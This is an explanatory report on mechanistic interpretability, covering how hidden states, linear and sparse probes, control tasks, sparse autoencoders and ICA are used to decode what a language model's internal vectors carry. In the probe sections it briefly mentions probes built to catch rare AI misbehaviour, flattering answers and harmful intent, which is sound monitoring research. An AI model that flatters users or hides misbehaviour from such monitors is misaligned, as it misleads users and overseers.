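# Reading the meaning of a single hidden state in a language model with sparse features

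## What a hidden state is and what it means to decode one

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. To do this, the network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of the text after each stage of processing. Decoding a hidden state means stating what information it carries, such as that the word is a plural noun or that the passage is about law. Researchers do this because people can't interpret the raw numbers directly, and because developers whose model goes wrong don't get an error trace like the one an ordinary program produces. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations.

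### From text to vectors

A model first splits text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, including the space before it, and a rarer word is split into several. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes this process for Pythia-70m, a small open model. "The man I saw yesterday" becomes five tokens: "The", " man", " I", " saw" and " yesterday". The splits do not follow grammar. In this model, "uphold" is a single token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds". Each token has a number in a vocabulary of 50,304 entries ("The" is number 510), which the model uses to look up a row in a table. The row is a vector of 512 numbers, and a given token has the same vector in every sentence.

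Six layers then revise these vectors. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and it is the only place where information can cross from one position to another. The second block, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds to it, so that for the token at position *j* and layer *ℓ*

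$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

where *O* is the contribution from attention and *m* the contribution from the MLP. The running vector *r* is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

In this report, "hidden state" means *r*, the residual stream at one position after one layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov mostly decompose the contributions *O* and *m*, because *r* is a sum of contributions and is harder to interpret. Since what they find in a contribution is added to the hidden state, their results apply to it indirectly.

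### What changes from layer to layer

At the start, the hidden state holds little more than the token's identity. One of the first changes is that the model joins the pieces of words split across tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split single-token English words in two and compared the state at the second piece with the intact word's state near the end of the network. In the 32-layer Llama 2-7B, the state for "ad" plus "vanced" ends up close to the state for "advanced", and the predicted continuations include "technology". When the split is "advance" plus "d", the model fails to join the pieces and predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

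To find where the joining happens, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of single components from a run that succeeded into a run that failed. For example, they could take the second layer's attention output from a run on "po" plus "or", insert it into a run on "err" plus "or", and see the late hidden state move towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, transferring this attention output closed 53 percent of the gap between failure and success, more than transferring the output of any other single component. In twelve models, the joining happened within the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. The meaning of a split word is therefore found at its last token, after the very first layers.

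*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes this joining as the first of four stages common to transformers. Its measurements fit that order, since attention in early layers goes disproportionately to the five preceding positions. The paper also says that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, illustrates how the middle and late layers differ. It uses a lens, which maps a hidden state to a ranked list of words. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the word "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, with "fruit" and "thinking" also near the top. In the final layers, the list switched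 to "edly", the next token. Across many texts, such abstract content appeared between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth.

Below 38 percent the word lists are mostly noise. The early states may hold no such content, or the lens may fail to find it. The same researchers ran one test without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ...", they replaced the country's starting vector with blends of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In the early layers the hidden state shifted smoothly with the blend. From about 38 percent onwards it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. The border therefore seems to be a property of the model, although the test covers only sixteen pairs of countries and does not rule out earlier content that the lens misses.

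### Concepts as directions

Sparse decoding rests on an assumption about how hidden states carry all this. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and a state is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength:

$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, each *d* is a direction (a feature) and each *a* is a weight. There are more features than *h* has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced this idea, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in small networks trained on synthetic data. The weights are also sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Sparsity is plausible because most of the concepts a model has learned are irrelevant to any given text, such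 as a sentence from a French lease.

Suppose a hidden state had only two dimensions and represented three concepts as arrows of length 1, evenly spaced around the origin. "Plural" points right, to (1, 0), "French" points up and to the left, to (−0.5, 0.87), and "legal" points down and to the left, to (−0.5, −0.87). The horizontal coordinate mixes all three concepts, even though each has its own direction. "Plural" raises it, while "French" and "legal" lower it by equal amounts. A value of −0.5 therefore fits a French text as well as a legal one, and a value of 0.5 could come from "plural" at half strength or from "plural" and "French" together.

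Sparsity makes the drawing readable. If one concept is active, the state lies on its arrow. If two are active, the state lies between their arrows, and a reader can still work out both weights as long as weights are never negative. If all three are active at full strength, the arrows cancel and the state is (0, 0), the same as when no concept is active. Some interference remains even when only one concept is active, since a purely "plural" state has a component of −0.5 along the "French" arrow. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another, which keeps the interference small.

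Mixed coordinates do not prove superposition, however. In a two-dimensional space, two concepts can be represented by perpendicular arrows at 45 degrees to the axes. Each coordinate then mixes both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than dimensions. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses "superposition" only for networks that linearly represent more features than their activations have dimensions.

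The distinction matters because much of the early case for superposition came from neurons, the individual units inside the MLP blocks. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Two papers from 2026 have weakened that case. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that flawed architecture and weak tools explain the mixed neurons in an early vision model. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neurons in one language model have one main function. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

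None of this settles the question for hidden states. An MLP block expands the vector into a larger set of neurons and then contracts it again, so the residual stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this type of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because it is more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

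Researchers have measured how few neurons a model needs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep per token fell with size from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew about twentyfold. For hidden states and their contributions, researchers usually choose the number of active features themselves. Solinsky and Pakhomov allowed 32 at a time, from dictionaries of up to 32,768, and accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the variance in nearly every component of Pythia-70m. They reached about the same figure on an untrained copy of the model,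 so a good sparse fit is weak evidence that the features are the model's own concepts.

The assumption that concepts are directions is disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its hidden states at four different strengths. This should not happen if strength only measures how much of a concept is present. He also found two vectors that each steered for one task and whose sum steered for an unrelated third. One can object that vectors optimized for such effects are not the model's natural features, but Hewitt answers that nobody has given a defensible definition of "natural". He grants that networks contain a surprising amount of linear structure. Some directions may still behave as the formula requires, but his experiments are a reason not to take this for granted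 in any particular case.

### Decodable, represented, used

Reading "plural" off a hidden state can support three claims of different strength. For example, a text that begins "The dogs that the woman sees" needs a plural verb such as "are".

Grammatical number is *decodable* from the hidden state at " dogs" if an outside reader, such as a probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples), can recover it from that vector. This is a weak claim, because the tokens " dog" and " dogs" have different starting vectors. Anyone with a list of plural nouns could sort them into singular and plural before the first layer has run, with all the knowledge of grammar coming from the list.

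The model *represents* number if something in the state stands for plurality itself. In the simplest case, this is a direction that varies with number across all sorts of nouns, and not with another trait that the plural nouns in a sample happen to share. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found one feature in Pythia-70m's starting vectors that is strongest on words such as "men", "women" and "children". In a test that contained only words for people, it would look like a general plural feature. Another feature covers "lamps", "trucks" and "tables". This model spreads plurality over several features, each with its own range of nouns.

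The model *uses* the representation if changing it changes what the model goes on to do. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a feature that the first MLP block adds to plural nouns. When they set its value on "dogs" to its value on "dog" in the matching singular sentence, the model's preference shifted towards singular verbs. A later feature that helps choose the verb moved, on average, 75 percent of the way to its value in the singular sentence. The reverse swap, from singular to plural, had a weaker effect. Plural nouns also carry features that can be changed without affecting the verb. Those features are decodable and may well represent number, but the choice of verb does not depend on them. The model could still use them for some other behaviour.

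Solinsky and Pakhomov's behaviourist account ties representation closely to use, because it holds that a feature gets its meaning from the causal chains between prompt and output. Their surplus plural features, however, are a good reason to distinguish the two.

An intervention can also mislead. The same study describes a feature in the fifth MLP block that makes plural verbs much more probable when researchers set it high on the last token of such a sentence. In ordinary runs, though, its value varies with the noun inside the clause, "woman", and not the subject, "dogs", so the model does not rely on it to make the verb agree with "dogs". To show convincingly that a feature is *causally used*, researchers therefore need to show that its ordinary values vary with the property and that changing it within that ordinary range alters the output.

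A hidden state may also have a property that the reading does not list. In one test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage with an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens's word lists. Those words did appear over the same passage when the researchers had first asked for the part of speech.

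### The two senses of "causal"

"Causally used" has the everyday sense of cause and effect. Research on transformers also applies "causal" to something unrelated, a rule about which positions a token may draw on. For position *j*, an attention block computes a weighted sum of vectors *v* from the permitted positions, with weights *a* that add up to 1. Under left-only attention, which the literature calls causal attention, the sum stops at the token itself:

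$$o_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} a_{ji}\, v_i$$

Under two-sided attention, which the literature calls bidirectional or non-causal, the sum runs over all *n* tokens of the text:

$$o_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ji}\, v_i$$

Pythia, Llama and similar models that write text one token at a time have left-only attention, so a hidden state cannot depend on later tokens. "Deer", for example, has the same form in the singular and the plural. The hidden state at "deer" is the same vector in "The deer was asleep" and "The deer were asleep" because the verb comes later, so no method can recover from it whether the noun is singular or plural. In "One deer", the word "one" comes earlier, so the state can carry that information. With two-sided attention, information from the later verb can also reach the state.

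The two contrasts are independent because the model may or may not use a feature under either rule. The rest of this report uses "causally used" and "merely decodable" for the first contrast, and "left-only" and "two-sided" for the second.

Some studies of decoding score a reading against labels, descriptions of what a feature responds to, or models in which researchers know the right answer. Others change a feature and measure the effect on the output. Still others compare readings of the same token made with and without access to the words that follow it.

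## Probes trained on labelled examples

The simplest way to decode a hidden state is to choose a property in advance and train a classifier to detect it. To look for French, for example, researchers collect texts, label each one 1 if it is French and 0 if it is not, run the model on all of them and store one hidden state per text. They then fit a linear probe, which turns a hidden state *h* into a score:

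$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here *w* holds one weight for each coordinate of *h*, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means "French". The usual fitting method, logistic regression, converts the score *s* into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

A linear probe's weights form a direction in the space of hidden states, and its score measures how far a state extends along that direction. The probe therefore suits a model that represents concepts as directions. But fitting the probe finds the direction that best separates the sample by label, and the model may represent the concept along a different one.

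Researchers test the probe on texts left out of the training set. Besides accuracy, they often report the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). In models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, they usually probe the last token, because it is the only one that can use information from the whole text. They should choose the layer using separate validation examples, because picking the layer with the best test score inflates the result.

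A probe can work with very few positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, wanted to know whether developers could train a detector for misbehaviour they had caught only a few times. They used spam as a stand-in, training probes to recognise it from one to ten spam emails. Using all 1,750 legitimate emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average, but the gain disappeared with 50 or more spam emails. Many of the probes pool the states of all tokens, so the results are only partly about single hidden states.

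### Probes restricted to a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe spreads its weights over every coordinate, which makes it hard to tell what it relies on. A *k*-sparse probe can give non-zero weights to at most *k* of its inputs. With *k* = 1, it is a threshold on one input.

Choosing the inputs is difficult because there are too many combinations to test them all. One layer of Pythia-70m has 2,048 neurons, which gives about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. Researchers therefore rank the inputs, for example by how much each input's average value differs between positive and negative examples, and then fit logistic regression on the top *k*. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks them by mutual information with the label, and repeats the ranking within each training split so that the held-out examples cannot influence the choice.

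Limiting a probe to k inputs makes sense only if individual inputs are likely to be meaningful. Each neuron in an MLP block passes through its own nonlinear function, which makes features more likely to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on each coordinate, so researchers apply k-sparse probes to neurons or to the features of a learned dictionary rather than to the raw coordinates of a hidden state.

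In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for more than 100 properties in the neurons of seven Pythia models. With probes limited to one neuron (*k* = 1), they found neurons in the middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single context. One was active on French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. When they fixed a French neuron at zero, the loss on French text rose by 8 percent in the smallest model and by 0.2 percent in the largest.

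In the early layers, single neurons could distinguish "social security" almost perfectly from phrases that shared just one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from everything else, because the neurons' other triggers did not overlap. A one-neuron probe can score almost perfectly on its own dataset even when the neuron responds to much more than the label describes.

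*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, compared dictionary features from the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so a search with *k* = 1 would miss most of what the dictionary contains. The 2026 estimates by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap suggest that mixed neurons are less common than they seemed in 2023. Individual neurons may therefore be readable, but many features of the hidden state may still not be found in them.

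### Why high accuracy can mislead

A probe learns from labels, so it may learn the task itself. For example, a powerful enough probe trained to identify parts of speech can memorise the answer for each word, whether or not the model represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task. "Dog" might become an adverb, and it keeps that tag in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

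$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly. Trained on the random tags, the same kind of probe got 71.2% right, so its selectivity was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right.

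| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe's extra 0.1 points are therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

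*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on random tags does not come from the probe alone. Its prompt-based method reached 74.48 percent on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a probe can predict the tag from the word's identity, which hidden states carry. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing probes on the same states than as an absolute measure of what a state contains.

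A control also has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict which states recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using more than position.

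Testing a probe on random labels does not rule out a confound, which is another property that correlates with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the target property. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing. A single dictionary feature reached an AUC of 0.82 on it, but the feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe that read only the last character would be highly selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, but it would not detect style.

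A probe can learn a property that only correlates with the intended one, and choosing better negative examples helps prevent this. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are names of people who are not politicians, the probe may detect anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If they are random words, it may detect any person. The dataset needs both kinds of negative example, though the probe may still detect another correlate that nobody thought of.

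### Do sparse features make better probes?

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns a dictionary of features and rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. If those features match the model's concepts, a probe should need only a few features. This should help most when labelled data is poor, since a probe with few weights is less able to fit noise. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

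The researchers took the hidden state at the last token after layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines, which used the hidden state directly, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the main comparison, the researchers used validation examples to pick the best method, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together. The difference in test AUC between the two picks measures how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs.

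| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 test sets with translated, altered or harder texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

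In one test on shifted data, a feature turned out to be narrower than its description. It was described as "mentions of living rooms" and detected that phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. After translation into French, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Other researchers had reported better results for SAE probes, and differences in the baselines seem to explain at least part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets when both used only the last token. The figure rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value across all tokens, then fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines could use all tokens too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions against attributing every conflicting result to pooling across tokens, since the studies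 also differ in their features, classifiers and models.

Defenders of SAEs mostly accept these numbers but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information about the token than the original state, so a probe on it is at a disadvantage. In their view, SAEs are for discovering concepts that nobody has specified, such as themes in a headline that predict clicks. A probe cannot do this because someone must first supply the labels.

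Kantamneni and colleagues' own experience partly supports this view. An SAE feature led them to suspect that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and the majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels they checked. Logistic regression could expose the same errors, but the lead researchers say in a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that existing SAE tools made such discoveries considerably easier. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for probes that detect flattery. The SAE probe was less accurate than a probe on the hidden state, but it put its weight on a few features that a person could inspect.

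The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because the experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. Neel Nanda, the senior researcher on the probing study, replies that a clear gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. He also had in mind a result from Google DeepMind, where Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

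Synthetic data help separate the two explanations. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds artificial hidden states from known features and tests how well a method identifies the active ones. A perfect SAE would make no errors, so Marks's objection does not apply. The best SAE reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained on labels reached 0.974 (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). At least some of the gap therefore comes from the SAEs themselves. It is harder to say how much of it carries over to real models. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that testing a single layer favours ordinary probes, which can combine many weak clues where the SAE has no matching feature. The person who replied agreed in principle but expected little difference.

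On this evidence, a linear probe on the hidden state is still the better choice for someone who has good labels and only wants a prediction. This does not settle whether SAEs are useful for finding out what to label.

### When the probe and the model disagree

A probe can also recover an answer that the model does not give. Ding and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Causal Tongue-Tie* using questions about cause and effect (hence "Causal" in the title). Each prompt contains a short story and a yes-or-no question, which the model should answer from the story. In 80 of the items, the story contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

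Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token, using only stories that agree with common sense. They paired each prompt asking whether A causes B with one asking whether B causes A. They then froze the probe and applied it to the 80 items that contradict common sense. Across nine models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was 96.9 to 100 percent accurate. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

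Several checks rule out simple explanations. The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5 percent of the items, so a lopsided answer key cannot explain the models' poor results. The probe still scored at least 0.919 at two layers fixed in advance, while passing intermediate states through the model's output layer gave only 0.500 to 0.583. Ding and Zhang also ran a control task in which they assigned a random label to each cause-effect pair, and selectivity was between 0.302 and 0.361.

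However, that control gives the same random label to a question and its reverse, so it can detect a probe that memorises word pairs but not one that relies on the direction of the question. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their direction label is partly confounded with the question's format. Some of the probe's accuracy may therefore come from the format, whereas the model has to combine the question with the story to answer correctly.

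The researchers consider a stricter test better support for their interpretation. Its six families of prompts distinguish direct causes from common causes and correlation, and include causal wording that conflicts with the evidence. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right every time. The test supports the claim that the hidden state carries causal direction, but it shows no mismatch between the state and the model's answer.

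Probe accuracy also depends on wording. When Ding and Zhang trained a separate probe for each of five phrasings, accuracy stayed above 0.96. When they trained a probe on one phrasing and tested it on another, average accuracy fell to 0.672, and some pairs of phrasings were at chance. The probes therefore do not rely on a single direction shared by all phrasings.

The answer format also matters. Qwen2.5-7B affirmed the correct direction in only 26.3 percent of cases when asked a plain causal question, but chose the correct arrow in 98.8 percent when offered "A → B" and "B → A" as options. The correct arrow was always listed first, which could have helped, but accuracy stayed below 40 percent when the options were "Yes, A causes B" and "No", again with the correct one first. The model seems able to report the direction in one format but not in another, so a wrong "no" is poor evidence that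 the information is missing.

Ding and Zhang tested whether a direction computed from the differences between paired prompts affects Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Removing the direction from a late layer shrank the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts of a pair by 96.3 percent, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving states along the direction barely changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers. Replacing the whole state with one from a matching common-sense item corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, while a state from a random item corrected 13. The direction has some influence on the output, but the experiments do not show that it controls the answer.

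A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the probe's label, in a form that this kind of probe can read. How specific that information is depends on the controls and the negative examples. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the information is absent. When Ding and Zhang left two related families of prompts out of their probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083, but the model still answered every question in that family correctly. The information was evidently still present, and the probe had learned a way of reading it that did not work for that family. Even a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Amnesic probing tests this by removing a property from the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

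## Splitting a hidden state into sparse features

A probe tests a hidden state for one property, which someone has to choose and label beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from a large sample of hidden states without labels, along with a rule for computing each feature's weight in a given state. The features with non-zero weights are the reading of that state.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

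An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix, which gives one score per feature. It then adds a constant to each score and applies a nonlinear function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The numbers in *a* are the weights of the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each weight by its feature's direction and adds up the results, along with a constant vector:

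$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m$$

Training adjusts both parts, but not the language model, to make the following loss small over many hidden states:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(|a_1| + |a_2| + \dots + |a_m|)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. A higher λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. The directions must have a fixed length, usually 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the weights. The loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that sparse, accurate codes will correspond to the model's own concepts, but they have to find out after training what each feature responds to.

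Many SAE variants differ only in the activation function σ. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, so it needs the sparsity penalty to produce sparse codes. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores, which fixes the number of features in advance. BatchTopK applies that limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so one token can use more features than another. JumpReLU sets scores below a per-feature threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs change the training instead. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the state on its own, which pushes general features into the smallest dictionary.

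### A worked example

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The state to decode is h = (1.2, 1.6). The simplest way to score a feature is to take its inner product with the state:

- d₁: 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 0 = 1.2
- d₂: 1.2 × 0 + 1.6 × 1 = 1.6
- d₃: 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0

A list of features ranked by score would name all three, yet h is exactly 2·d₃. The other two have positive scores only because their directions overlap with d₃. What σ does with the scores determines whether the overlap ends up in the reading:

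| Rule for turning scores into weights | Weights of d₁, d₂, d₃ | Rebuilt state | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every score | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.00 |
| Subtract 1.7, then ReLU | 0, 0, 0.3 | (0.18, 0.24) | 2.89 |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 0, 1.6, 2.0 | (1.2, 3.2) | 2.56 |
| TopK with *k* = 1 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.7 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |

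Using every score produces a rebuilt state twice as long as the original, and the error is as large as if the code had been empty. ReLU with a constant of −1.7 picks the right feature but reduces it to 15 percent of its strength, because it subtracts 1.7 from the score. JumpReLU avoids this reduction by using 1.7 only to decide whether the feature is active.

The penalty on the weights also shrinks them. With λ = 0.2, the loss for this state is lowest when d₃ has a weight of 1.9 rather than 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

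A threshold of 1.7 on every feature would be too strict for other states. The state 1.5·d₁ scores 1.5, 0 and 0.9, so all three features would drop out. A trained encoder can do better, because the weights it uses to detect a feature don't have to match the feature's direction. For example, it can detect d₁ with the weights (1, −0.75), which give a score of 1.5 for 1.5·d₁ but 0 for h, since 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0.

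A more basic ambiguity is that the code 1.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂ also rebuilds h exactly. The SAE's loss is lower for 2·d₃ because that code's weights sum to 2.0 instead of 2.8. If the model had combined two separate concepts, d₁ and d₂, the hidden state would be the same vector and the SAE would still output 2·d₃. The choice of d₃ rests on the assumption that codes are sparse, which we can't confirm from h alone.

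### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually report three numbers for an SAE. The first is L0, the average number of active features per token. Earlier work found the most interpretable features at an L0 of about 20 to 200. The second is explained variance, the share of the variation among hidden states that the reconstructions capture:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

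Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state, and the sums run over many tokens. SAEs with the same L0 can explain very different shares of the variance in different models. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 features and about 20 active per token explained 94 percent of the variance in a layer of Pythia-160M, but only 73 percent in a layer of Gemma-2-2B.

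Explained variance treats all variation alike, whether or not it matters to the model. Researchers therefore also replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, let the model run on, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often convert the result into a score between two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss when the state is all zeros. Suppose the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0. The score is 6.8/7.0, or about 0.97, but it is this high only because zeroing the state raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.2, which means the model gives the correct token about 18 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The raw rise in loss is therefore more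 informative than the score.

Perfect reconstruction would not prove that the features mean anything. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could store one direction for every hidden state. It would reconstruct each state exactly with an L0 of 1, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

### Independent component analysis

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and several groups have looked for ways to get a dictionary with less. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method from the 1990s. Liu and Han reason that a meaningful direction should be selective, with most tokens scoring near zero on it and a few scoring very high or very low. A random direction mixes so many influences that its scores follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. ICA therefore searches for the directions whose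 scores look least Gaussian.

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 97 for a direction that scores 0 on 99 percent of tokens and +10 or −10, equally often, on the rest. Liu and Han found that SAE directions also have high excess kurtosis, although SAE training does not explicitly optimize for it.

Their procedure for one layer starts with a million hidden states. It divides each state by its length, because a few tokens have enormous states that would otherwise dominate, and subtracts the average. Next it whitens the data, which means transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and every direction has a variance of 1. After this step, variance can no longer distinguish one direction from another. Finally, an algorithm called FastICA rotates the axes until the scores along them are as non-Gaussian as possible. The scores *s*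 for a state are

$$s = W K \left( \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} - \mu \right)$$

where μ is the average, *K* is the whitening matrix and *W* is the rotation.

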